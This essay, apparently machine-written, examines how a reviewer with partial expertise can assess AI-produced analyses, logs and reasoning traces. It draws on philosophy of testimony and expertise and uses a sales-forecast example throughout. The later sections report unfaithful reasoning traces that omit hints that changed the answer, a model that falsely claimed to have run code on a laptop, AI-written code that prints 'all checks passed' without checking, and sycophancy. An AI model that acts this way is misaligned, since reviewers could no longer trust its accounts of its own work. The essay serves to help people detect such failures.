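# How partially expert reviewers can assess AI work products they depend on

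## What does it mean to depend on work one can only partly judge?

People now commission analyses, datasets, computer code and mathematical proofs from AI systems in fields they only partly understand. The reviewer is the person who must decide whether to rely on the result, and the producer is the human or AI system that did the work. The producer hands over a work product, which consists of the final report and the records behind it. A reviewer with partial expertise can judge some steps of the work but not all of them. Can such a reviewer weigh the records on their merits, or must they take the producer's word? Philosophers of science took up a version of this problem decades ago because scientists in large teams face it every day.

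A marketing manager at a garden furniture firm might ask an AI system to forecast next spring's sales and get back a short report predicting a rise of 8%, along with the sales data, the code, some charts, a table of test scores and a log, which is a step-by-step record of the run. After a few years at the firm, the manager can judge much of this, including whether the product list is current, whether the promotions fall in the right weeks, and whether last April's dip reflects weak demand or a shortage of chairs in the warehouse. But the manager cannot judge whether the statistical model is suitable, whether the test scores are good for this kind of forecast, or whether the code computes the margin of error correctly.

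The manager can judge some items only in part. Suppose that, according to the log, the program dropped 212 orders as outliers, values so far from the rest that they look like mistakes. The manager recognises some of them as a hotel chain's bulk purchases from last May. Those were real sales, and the chain will probably order again. A statistician who didn't know the chain could easily have accepted the deletion. But the manager doesn't know how much the deletion changed the forecast, or whether it might be defensible in a model of ordinary retail demand.

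### Believing on someone else's evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asked what entitles a person to a belief when somebody else holds the evidence for it. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a claim p, and a layman, B, has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe p too. These reasons are unusual because they concern A, such as A's training and whether A really carried out the necessary inquiry, and do not bear on p directly. The case for p does not get stronger when B finds out about A's evidence. If B relies on C, who relies on A, the chain must end with someone who has the evidence.

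The claim that B has no evidence for p is open to doubt. Most philosophers treat testimony as evidence, and denying that it is creates a problem for Hardwig's own account, in which experts constantly rely on other experts. An expert who took a premise from a colleague would have no evidence for that premise to pass on. Hardwig foresaw a dispute over the word "evidence" and fell back on the weaker point that B's reasons, whatever one calls them, depend logically on A's. That is still a difficulty for the reviewer, because excellent credentials do not improve A's evidence if it is bad.

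Hardwig's layman may not have done the expert's inquiry, may not be competent to do it, may be unable to assess the merits of the expert's evidence, and may not even understand that evidence. Some of these limits can apply without the others. Hardwig could follow studies of how mass media affect voters but could not judge their methods, and could not even read the papers that support relativity theory. The manager looking at the table of test scores is in roughly the same position as Hardwig reading the media studies.

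Hardwig thinks a layman may expose a few quacks by asking the right questions, but only the obvious ones. Asking other experts to rank the expert means relying on more experts. A layman can even raise a devastating objection, but it takes someone with the expert's expertise to see that it is devastating. Hardwig concludes that the rational layman usually defers, and adds in a footnote that a patient should not read up a little on an illness and then make the diagnosis. The one large exception is that a layman may reasonably refuse to defer on the ground that the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among peers, who can test a biased colleague's argument for themselves.

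This verdict assumes that one party is the expert on p, but the forecast rests on many claims, and on the one about the hotel orders the manager is the expert and the producer the layman. Expertise is also divided in Hardwig's main example, a 1983 paper with 99 authors on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. About 50 physicists put in perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that mattered. Hardwig reports that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper came about. They were all experimental physicists, and so partly expert reviewers of one another's work, but a rule of deferring to "the expert" would have done little to help them decide whom to believe on which point.

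Hardwig returned to the subject in 1991 with a general principle, which Kappel (2014) examines in *Believing on Trust*. Its version for knowledge is that if B knows that A knows p, then B knows p. Hardwig defended the principle at length, though he admitted that such knowledge is in a sense blind, because B may never have the reasons behind it. Kappel shows that the principle hardly needs defending. Nobody can know what is false, so "A knows p" entails p, and B, who knows that A knows p, can infer p and therefore knows it too.

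The derivation is short because its premise assumes the hard part, that B knows that A knows. Kappel argues that members of large projects mostly lack sufficient evidence that their colleagues did their share properly, and believe it on trust. Hardwig held that A must also deserve the trust, by being truthful, competent and conscientious, though whether an AI system can be trustworthy in the way a colleague can is a further question. Kappel understands trust as a disposition to believe a source without first working out that the source is reliable. It can yield knowledge if it discriminates between sources and drops when there are signs of trouble. Partial expertise helps a reviewer meet that condition. The manager who spots the hotel orders has noticed a sign of trouble that a complete outsider would have missed, and should trust the forecast less. Where the manager could not recognise trouble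 at all, as in the code for the margin of error, noticing none is very little evidence that the work is sound.

### Opaque, translucent and the grey zone

Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, drew on field observation of working scientists to propose a finer distinction than Hardwig's between laymen and experts. A scientist depends opaquely on a colleague when she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's work herself and to assess it in depth. If she has that expertise but did not do the work, her dependence is translucent. Rolin notes in *Trust in Science* that researchers team up because the work would take one person too long or cost too much, and sometimes because it calls for different specialties. Translucent dependence therefore commonly arises when people with the same training divide a long job, and opaque dependence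 when the job needs more than one specialty.

Wagenknecht places the many cases that are neither wholly opaque nor wholly translucent in a grey zone, and the partly expert reviewer belongs there. Because the definitions apply to a piece of work as a whole, the zone can contain quite different situations. One reviewer may half-understand every step, while another understands six steps perfectly and four not at all. The manager is mostly the second kind of reviewer, for whom it matters a great deal whether the errors are in the steps they understand or the ones they don't.

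Records make translucent dependence possible. *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity* (Jebeile, 2018) explains Wagenknecht's view that scientists mostly share experimental evidence in material form, as a photograph, a page from a laboratory notebook, a frozen sample or a file. A colleague who can interpret the file can decide whether it supports a claim without relying on the experimenter's opinion. Her dependence is translucent rather than transparent because she still has to assume that the experimenter performed the experiment correctly. Otherwise, the file itself may mislead her.

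Jebeile then finds that lack of training is only one source of opacity. Her example is the Herschel Space Observatory, a telescope that collected long-wavelength radiation from 2009 to 2013. Its images came from a long sequence of processing, in which raw signals became readings in physical units, then data fit for scientific analysis, and finally maps combining several wavelengths. Different centres handled different stages, so an error at one stage could pass unnoticed into the next.

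Some of the opacity was deliberate. One consortium of astronomers was guaranteed a tenth of the observing time in return for building an instrument, and its six groups each had ten to twenty months to use their own data before others could see them. The maker of the star-tracker, the device that tells a telescope where it is pointing, refused to say how it worked, and the scientists had to monitor and correct its inaccuracy themselves. Openness would not have removed the other obstacles. Jebeile mentions that planners expected Euclid, a later space telescope, to send down about 850 gigabits of compressed data a day. People who use a processing program have seldom read its code, and even someone who has read it cannot follow a calculation with so many steps, although each step makes sense on its own. All this makes it hard to tell whether a strange result comes from the calibration, the measurement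 or the processing. A manager who receives a complete folder of data and code still faces the volume of data and the length of the calculations.

According to Jebeile, the astronomers came to trust their maps through repeated exchanges in which users reported oddities and developers revised the software, until the corrections stopped. This took two to four years, depending on the product, and went faster because one astrophysicist, Vera Könyves, understood enough of each specialty to mediate. This is a sensible account of how trust grows in practice, but it is weaker as a guarantee, because the end of complaints shows only that users had stopped noticing faults. They won't report an error that makes the results look the way everyone expects. The manager has one forecast, perhaps a week to decide, and no such history of corrections to rely on.

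Some reviewers are worse off still, because they cannot read the original work and need someone to translate it. Vicky Kirby's *Quantum Anthropologies* (2011), a book of critical theory, takes its quantum mechanics almost entirely from Karen Barad's *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007), which interprets the physicist Niels Bohr's ideas in a way that departs from his own presentation of them. Readers who can consult the physics literature may at least look for disagreement, even where they cannot follow the derivations, but those who have only Barad's account cannot easily tell which parts are settled physics and which are Barad's interpretation. A manager who cannot read code and asks the AI system to explain its code in plain English depends on the same system for both the work and the translation.

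### Kinds of partial expertise

The manager knows garden furniture and the people who buy it, but not the method. A statistician from another industry might see at once that the program had tested its model on the same months it learned from, which makes any model look better than it is, but would see nothing odd in the missing hotel orders. Having both reviewers would not be enough, since somebody must also connect what each knows. Andersen (2016), in *Collaboration, Interdisciplinarity, and the Epistemology of Contemporary Science*, calls this skill "interlocking expertise", which means understanding another field's key concepts well enough to join one's own contribution to it. The manager uses a little of it when matching the model's "seasonal term" to the spring rush. Andersen cautions that people who learn a field in simplified form must still defer to those who know the details.

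The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described another kind of expertise, interactional expertise, which Physics World's *Spot the physicist* likens to being fluent in a field's language without being able to take full part in its work. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to advance the field. Collins, who had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, tested the idea in the mid-2000s. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), he answered seven questions set by an expert in the subject and persuaded a panel of physicists that the answers came from an experienced colleague. *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a more elaborate trial with eight technical questions that also tested other physicists and other sociologists. Collins's marks compared well with those of the gravitational-wave physicists.

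So a person can learn a field's language without practising in the field, but it is less clear how much this helps a reviewer. The tests graded answers to questions and did not check whether Collins could find a fault in a data file. He had also been immersed in the field since 1972, which is more preparation than most reviewers can manage. Andersen complains that Collins and Evans say little about what the ability consists of, beyond interacting "interestingly" with specialists. *Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* argues that people who can converse well enough to ask scientists useful questions are not yet interactional experts, and that their ability needs its own category. After an afternoon with the forecast, the manager has at most this lesser ability.

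### What a record can be asked

A reviewer can learn different things from the different records in a work product. Data may be raw, like the firm's original list of orders, or processed, like the same list after the program has removed 212 of them. Code shows what a program would do, but the code in the folder may not be the version that ran. Intermediate outputs are results produced on the way to the final one, such as a table, a plot or a test score. The surrounding software may write a log automatically as each step runs, or the AI system may write one itself. Many AI models also produce a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. All of these can help a reviewer establish provenance, meaning which run, dataset or step a reported value came from.

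Suppose the table of test scores gives an average error of 6%. The program got this figure by holding back the last three months of past sales, predicting them, and comparing the predictions with what happened. A reviewer can ask whether the table is authentic, meaning that the run produced it and nobody wrote or altered it afterwards. The answer depends on who controlled the file, and knowing about furniture or statistics helps little in finding it. An authentic table can still be inaccurate. The arithmetic may be wrong, or the 6% may be the real score of an earlier model that the program discarded. Reporting a real value for the wrong experiment, metric or run is misattribution, and a reviewer who checks only that the number appears somewhere in the records will miss it.

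An authentic record can be inaccurate. Until the astronomers corrected Herschel's pointing, genuine readings could put an object slightly in the wrong place. A record can also be accurate without being authentic, as when a producer loses a log and retypes it correctly from memory.

A record's evidential significance is how strongly it supports or undermines a claim. A record can be authentic and accurate but hardly support the claim at all. The test covered October, November and December, when hardly anybody buys garden chairs, so a small error in those months is little evidence of how accurate a spring forecast will be. The manager can see this from knowing the trade, without any statistics. But if the producer repeats the test on last year's spring months and the error is 11%, the manager will want to know whether that is good enough to order stock on, and part of that answer depends on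 how such models usually behave.

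## Is an AI's account of its own work something a reviewer can rely on?

The manager who learns that the forecast missed last spring's sales by 11% could ask the AI system whether that is good enough. Suppose it replies that 11% is respectable for a seasonal product, and that the program compared three models, kept the best one, and dropped the 212 orders because they looked like typing errors. If a statistician on the staff had said this, the manager would have some reason to believe it. Philosophers disagree about where that reason comes from, and on some accounts a machine cannot provide it.

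### What a speaker's belief adds

A manager who cannot judge the scores can treat a statistician's word as evidence of what they show. The statistician has looked at the scores, her training makes her belief about them likely to be true, and she has said what she believes. Her word would be weaker evidence if she were incompetent, because her belief could easily be wrong, or if she were dishonest, because she might not report it truthfully.

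Some philosophers hold that the hearer gets more than a sign. On the inheritance view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out, the hearer's belief rests on whatever evidence justifies the speaker's. If a mathematician proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true, the friend's belief rests on the proof, though the friend has never seen it. Hardwig, by contrast, thought the layman's reasons concern only the expert. The inheritance view has trouble with a case in which two detectives both report that exactly one thief robbed a restaurant, but one has excellent evidence that it was Steph and the other that it was Seth. Someone who hears only "there was one thief" from each seems justified in believing it, yet on the inheritance view that person's evidence points to two different culprits. A reviewer who has an analysis done twice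 and gets the same conclusion may be in this position if the two runs reached it from incompatible readings of the data.

Other philosophers think that a speaker offers an assurance rather than evidence. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling As Inviting To Trust*, distinguishes telling a person something from merely asserting it in that person's presence. A speaker who tells the hearer something invites trust and takes on part of the responsibility if relying on it turns out badly, whereas one who just displays a belief leaves the hearer responsible for what to make of it. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, likewise holds that a statement is a reason to believe because the speaker assumes responsibility for its truth. Defenders of this view point out that an assurance has to be intentional, while evidence such as a fingerprint can be left by accident.

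The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected with an example about an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows the friend as well as you do, overhears. The friend assured only you, but it is hard to see why that should make your belief better supported than Evelyn's. The objection seems right about how likely the belief is to be true. But the assurance does entitle you to complain to your friend if the shop is shut, and a firm that hires a forecaster pays partly for that right.

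### Learning from words

Lackey's book *Learning from Words* (2008) goes further, arguing that hearers learn from reliable statements, whatever the speaker believes. Her best-known case is a schoolteacher, Stella, who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because she thinks her faith has no place in the classroom. On Lackey's view, Stella's pupils come to know that modern humans descend from *Homo erectus*, although Stella doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. Zimmerman (2008) found this case compelling in a review of the book.

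A stranger case makes the same point without a textbook. Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her consistently mistake each animal for another. Whenever she sees a cow, for example, she believes it is a horse. Surgeons then alter the lesion so that whenever she tries to report a horse, she reports a cow. The two faults cancel, so everything she says about these animals is right, even though her beliefs about them are all false and she never says what she believes.

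Faulkner (2009), who reviewed the book for *Mind*, did not think that either case showed what Lackey wanted it to show. Stella passes on what biologists know, and it is enough that someone earlier in the chain knew it. One can learn about animals from Bertha, but only as one learns the temperature from a thermometer. A person who has checked her past reports can infer from "cow" that there is a cow. Faulkner calls this ordinary inductive knowledge, which differs from taking someone's word.

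Faulkner's two answers apply to different claims in the AI system's reply. The claim that 11% is respectable for a seasonal product could be like Stella's lesson. Models of this kind learn from a great deal of human writing, some of it by forecasters who knew what errors to expect, and the reply may pass on what they knew. The claim that the program compared three models can't be passed on in this way, because nobody knew it before the run took place. If the manager can learn it from the reply at all, it must be the way one learns from Bertha, which requires evidence that the system's statements about its own runs tend to be true.

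Zimmerman objected on different grounds. People generally care about truth when they form beliefs, but about many other things when they decide what to say. Liars and flatterers vastly outnumber people like Stella, so a sensible hearer wants to know what the speaker really thinks. This is a good argument about people, but it loses much of its force for a speaker that may have no beliefs to conceal. Flattery is still a concern in another form, because language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to produce whatever agrees with the user.

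Lackey requires both that the hearer have positive reasons for accepting a statement and that the speaker in fact be reliable. In one of her examples, Fred believes a supposed bird expert recommended by a trustworthy friend, but the friend is mistaken and the expert is unreliable about birds. Fred's belief is reasonable, but he still lacks knowledge. A manager who adopts an AI system on a colleague's recommendation could be in the same position.

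Zimmerman noticed that any appeal to reliability depends on how the method is described. Fred's method could be described as trusting this woman about birds, which is unreliable, or as trusting people his friend recommends, which is reliable. The manager faces the same choice between descriptions. A system may be reliable at data analysis in general, less so at sales forecasting, and quite unreliable at describing which orders it removed and why. The manager needs to know how reliable it is at the last of these, which probably nobody has measured.

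### A speaker without beliefs

Most definitions of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and an intention is a state of mind. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that present AI systems have no such states, while granting that philosophers are not certain of this. On that presumption, AI output is not testimony under most definitions. Lackey's definition is looser, since it also counts an act of communication that a hearer reasonably takes as meant to convey something. Bell proposes keeping the definitions as they are and reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, but only where the two are alike in the relevant respects.

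An AI system's account of its own work looks like a person's account. The reply about the 212 orders, for example, reads like a colleague's explanation. Whether the comparison holds in other respects depends on whether the system has something like beliefs. If it has none, its statements can be neither sincere nor insincere, and the manager only has to ask how often such statements match the facts. If it has something like beliefs but its statements do not express them, the same question is harder to answer. A long run of true statements would then be weaker evidence that its next one is true, because the system might be telling the truth only while that suited some other purpose, as liars do when they are careful to be accurate about small things.

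Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that scientists can't rely on an AI's statement for the same reasons they rely on an instrument or an expert. They rely on a mercury thermometer because they understand the physical process that moves the mercury, and on a simulation because it carries out a procedure that a theory supports. They rely on an expert because they presume that experts follow good practice and are honest. Deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, trains a network of adjustable numbers until its outputs match a large set of examples. The finished network has no procedure that people can read, and nobody can inspect its reasons as they might question an expert's. Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but that they need a new kind of justification.

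Duede argues that past success alone is not enough to justify relying on a system. Networks that score equally well on a test may behave very differently in use, and real data contain far more rare events, such as a hotel chain's bulk order, than a test set can cover. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, adds that past success does not guarantee success in new settings. These arguments may set too high a standard, since we often sensibly rely on people and medicines because of their record in similar cases. But they do show that a system's good forecasting record is poor evidence that it accurately describes how it made its forecasts.

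### Trust without anyone to trust

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, bases a general argument about science on the lack of a responsible speaker. Research teams cannot work unless their members accept contributions they lack the expertise to check, which Koskinen calls opaque dependence, so they have to trust one another. Koskinen distinguishes this trust, which a person can betray, from mere reliance. A climber relies on a rope but is not wronged if it snaps. Scientists trust their colleagues not to commit fraud or work carelessly, and to make acceptable choices where the evidence leaves room for judgement.

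In science, peer review, training and rules on record-keeping safeguard this trust, but they also depend on reviewers being honest and thorough and on researchers documenting their work truthfully. So some trust is always needed, and it makes sense only towards agents who can answer for what they do.

Scientists can rely on ordinary instruments they don't understand because somebody understands each one and can answer for it. A biologist who has no idea how a microscope works, for example, can trust the people who designed it. Koskinen argues that for some AI systems there is no such person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know everything about the process that bears on its result. The calculations in a large neural network are opaque in this way to everyone, including the people who built it. Users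 cannot trust the system itself, because it is not an accountable agent, and they cannot trust somebody who fully understands it, because nobody does. On this argument, scientists rely on these systems blindly, and the usual account of how science manages dependence does not cover them.

Koskinen's example is a small printed patch that looks to people like a jumble of bright colours. Researchers designed it to fool image classifiers, which are programs that name the objects in pictures. When the patch is placed anywhere in a photograph, the classifier labels the whole scene a toaster. Nobody entirely understands why it works so well. Koskinen remarks that a scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but could easily miss an equally bad mistake that looked less silly.

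Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could form one extended agent, with the human answering for both. One argument for this is that people rely on their own memories without knowing how memory works. She replies that science does not accept "it came to me" as a justification. Researchers must make a public case for a claim so that others can examine it, though the case need not resemble the thinking that produced the claim. When an opaque classifier is the only ground for a claim, there may be no separate case to examine.

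The argument is narrower than its title suggests. Koskinen claims only that no existing account reconciles the use of AI results with the view that science depends on trust, not that the results are false or that nobody should use them. How far the argument applies also depends on what the AI system produces. A classifier's label comes with no reasoning that a person could follow. The manager's forecast came from a program that the AI system wrote, and a statistician could read and rerun that program, although the system itself may be opaque. Others can therefore examine the case for the forecast, even if the manager cannot judge all of it. The system's explanation of why it dropped the 212 orders is more like the classifier's label, insofar as it is offered as a description of what happened inside the system.

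### Two replies

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disputes the inference that if an AI system is opaque, nobody is responsible for what it produces. Parents of a three-year-old do not fully understand why the child acts as it does, and the child's brain is more complicated than any AI system, but they are answerable for the damage it causes. Human researchers are opaque too. They cannot list all the assumptions and mental processes behind their conclusions, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations after the fact. If responsibility required complete understanding, nobody could take responsibility for a researcher's findings, including the researcher. Peters proposes that developers can be responsible for a system if they are able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and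 is reliable. Demanding more would give companies an excuse for their products' mistakes.

Peters is persuasive about blame, but the example of the child also shows that this sort of responsibility does little for a reviewer. Making parents pay for a broken window gives no one a reason to believe the child's account of how it broke. Similarly, a developer may be fully liable for a bad forecast without knowing whether this particular run compared three models. The other half of Peters's proposal, monitoring and testing, would help the manager, but Peters concedes that the checks on AI systems may not yet be as thorough as those on scientists.

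Ortmann (2025) gives a counterexample from practice in *Of Opaque Oracles*. Scientists depend on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, although its inner workings are as opaque as any classifier's. Ortmann argues that people can rely on an opaque system without trusting it, but only if trustworthy people have shown with compelling tests that it is reliable for the task in question.

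That second condition restores much of what Koskinen wanted. It moves trust from the people who understand the system to the people who tested it, which seems an improvement because testers can be fully competent without knowing how the system works. AlphaFold2's testers were the organisers of a regular contest, who compared entrants' predictions with structures that laboratories had worked out. They treated a score of 90 on their main measure as equivalent to an experimental result. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog sceptical of the larger claims for AlphaFold2, it was the first system to reach that score.

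Even so, AlphaFold's good score in the contest only supports trusting its predictions for proteins like those in the contest. For an unusual protein, a user has to judge whether the score applies, which already takes some expertise. The same blog cites a survey in which only 6% of structural biologists usually or always trusted AlphaFold's results, and it notes that laboratories have kept publishing experimental structures in growing numbers. But Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that scientists take most of the predictions at face value and build further models on them, for instance in drug discovery, and that experiments come much later.

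The AlphaFold2 example therefore answers Koskinen's argument where someone has independently checked the system's output. The manager can hope for such a check on the forecast, because spring chair sales will show whether it was right. An AI system's account of its own work is harder to test, because a reviewer would need to know what the system actually did and compare that with the account.

### What people see in a reasoning trace

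*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) makes part of that comparison by testing whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. People tend to read a trace as the story of how the answer came about. To identify the actual influences, the researchers deleted a single earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. They switched off the random variation in the model's output so that only the deletion could have caused the change. A second AI model judged whether the two versions differed in meaning, and the researchers discarded borderline cases and checked 200 of its judgements by hand.

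The study used 15 school arithmetic problems and 30 reasoning traces from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which had solved all the problems correctly. Each of its 50 questions showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had changed the target when deleted. Participants had to identify that sentence, with a hint showing how the target would have begun without it. Random guessing would score 25%.

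The 80 participants all had degrees and spoke English as their first language, and the best scorers earned a bonus. Scores averaged 29% and ranged from 12% to 48%. A background in science or engineering made no difference, nor did a higher degree, regular use of AI, or time spent on a question.

One example shows why the participants' task was difficult. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence in the trace states that each sprint is 60 metres. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" had an effect, but deleting the earlier sentence that restates the problem and gives the 60 metres did not, even though most people would guess that the target depended on it. In a question about a dance class, however, the target divided 16 by 4, and most participants correctly traced it to a sentence proposing to work out 25% of 16.

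Agreement among participants helped a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, and that choice was right 40% of the time, which is better than the average individual did. A reviewer who relied on agreement among colleagues would still have been wrong more often than not. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is worse than guessing, which suggests that something in those traces drew people towards the wrong sentences.

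The test may be harder than a reviewer's real task. The 60 metres appeared in the original problem as well as in the restatement, so the model could still find the figure after the restatement was deleted. A participant who picked the restatement was wrong about the effect of deleting it, but not obviously wrong about where the figure came from. The arithmetic was also easy and always correct, so the experiment does not show that people would miss a wrong sum in a trace. It does undermine the habit of reading a trace as a history, in which the system noticed this and therefore did that. Levy and colleagues recommend treating the text as an object to investigate. Partial expertise in the subject seems unlikely to help people read a trace more accurately, given that scientific training did not.

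A trace can also leave out what mattered. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, and planted hints are an artificial test. But where the trace omitted the hint, a reader would have found a complete and sensible-looking argument with no sign that the hint had changed the answer.

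An AI's reports of its own actions can be more plainly wrong. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce described its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model, which could not run code during the tests. The model's replies still described running programs, and in one conversation its explanation was that it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers across. Programming expertise could not have exposed this from the reply alone, but a user who knew which tools the model had could see at once that it was false.

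### Who wrote the log

How far the manager can rely on the log in the folder depends largely on what wrote it. If the surrounding software keeps the log, the entry about the 212 orders is there because a program counted the rows before and after the deletion and recorded the difference. People who understand the logging program wrote it and can answer for it, so it is the ordinary kind of instrument that gave Koskinen no trouble. If the AI system writes the log, it produces the entry the same way it produces the rest of its prose. The number may well be right, especially if the system's input included the program's output, but nothing in the process guarantees that the entry matches what happened, or that anything happened at all.

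An automatic record of an AI system's work can be hard to tell apart from the system's own account, because AI systems write much of the code that runs, including the lines that print messages. A program can print "all checks passed" because it ran the checks, or because the AI system added a line that prints those words regardless. The software writes the log in both cases, but in the second the log contains only the AI system's own claim. A manager who cannot read code can ask someone who can whether the message depends on a check, which is a much smaller request than a review of the whole program. The manager can also find out whether the AI system was able to edit the log after the run.

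A software log holds only what somebody arranged to record, and it can be accurate about a foolish step. It will show that the program removed 212 orders at 10.42 and that the step finished without errors, but not whether removing them was a good idea. The manager has to turn to the narrated account for that, where the AI wrote that the orders were removed because they looked like typing errors.

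The manager probably cannot find out whether that was the real cause of the deletion. But the manager can still judge whether it is a good reason, because, as Koskinen observes of human scientists, the case for a claim does not depend on the thinking that led to it. The order for 400 chairs would be a typing error if the hotel chain had wanted 40, but the firm's invoices will show that the chain ordered, received and paid for 400.

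## How should a reviewer combine the producer's track record with a partial check?

The invoices show the manager what happened to the hotel chain's order, but not whether the rest of the forecast is sound. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* observes that a person who hears conflicting experts can try to assess either the issue or the experts. Philosophers have mostly recommended assessing the experts, since a novice who could settle the issue would hardly need them. The manager can do a little of both and needs a way to combine the results.

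### Five sources of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He listed five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records. He meant all five for judging people, and some work better than others when the producer is an AI system.

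A novice who can follow an argument's premises and see that they support its conclusion has what Goldman calls direct justification. A novice who can't may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies, though he distrusts them because well-coached witnesses give them too. AI systems reply quickly and smoothly to good and bad objections alike, so the manager learns little from how well the system defends its forecast. Direct justification works as well for AI systems as for human experts. If the system argues that nobody buys 400 garden chairs at once, for example, the manager knows that the premise is false.

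Agreement can be worth nothing even among people. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and uses probability to show that counting the followers adds nothing. Suppose X and Y both believe a claim H. Their two opinions together multiply the odds on H by

[P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X does, H is false)].

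The second bracket is 1 ÷ 1 for a blind follower, and it also equals 1 if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake.

AI systems can fail this test without consulting one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although nothing public links the two. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model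 scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which model that was. If a manager asks three AI systems whether an 11% error is good enough and all three answer yes, their agreement may be little more evidence than one system's answer.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners regard as fundamental. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a score on a standard test, but the score belongs to one version of the system. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI tool for rating teaching videos with two different underlying models. On a five-point scale, the tool's ratings differed from the experts' consensus by an average of 0.85 points with one model and 0.87 with the other. But it overrated the visual side of the videos by 0.67 points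 with a Gemini model and by only 0.06 with a GPT model. Part of this gap may be because the GPT model was given only sampled frames. Even so, a user who had learned to discount the tool's praise for visuals would have discounted it too much after a switch from Gemini to GPT, and could not have learned this from the overall score.

A producer's interests and biases are often the easiest things for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Instructions can bias an AI system's work even though it has no fee to protect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents opposing personas and found that they produced diverging analyses of the same datasets. An AI reviewer passed analyses from the opposing personas at similar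 rates. People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the analyses, and most of these judges found no major methodological error in 31. The manager should therefore read the instructions as well as the results, especially if the instructions came from a sales director who wanted a rise.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best source of evidence. He argued that novices can learn which of an expert's past answers were right because a question that is hard at one time can be easy later. Hardly anyone in 2001 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, by June the manager can check the forecast of spring chair sales against actual sales without knowing any statistics.

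The firm can compare a spring forecast with actual sales only once a year, and the AI system may change several times before the next spring. But the manager can give the new version last year's data and ask it to make last year's forecast, a test that would be unfair for a human forecaster who remembers how the year went. The test is fair for the AI system only if last spring's sales appear nowhere in the folder or in the model's training data.

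### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose the record shows that the AI system is right more often than the manager. On a view called preemptionism, the manager should then set their own reasons aside and adopt the system's answer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) traces the main argument for this view to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. The argument is that if an authority reliably outperforms you, any compromise between its view and yours will make you wrong more often than following it.

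The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the system is right 90% of the time and the manager 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. If the manager tosses a coin whenever the two disagree, the final answer will be right only 80% of the time, compared with 90% if she always follows the system.

Lange objects that an authority may not have considered everything the user knows, and that users are tempted to assume an AI system has because of its record. AI systems also lack many of the signs, such as hesitation, that show when a human expert is working beyond their expertise. A doctor who abandons their own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has no other reasoning to replace it. Lange prefers a total evidence view, in which the user treats the system's output as a strong reason and weighs it with their other reasons.

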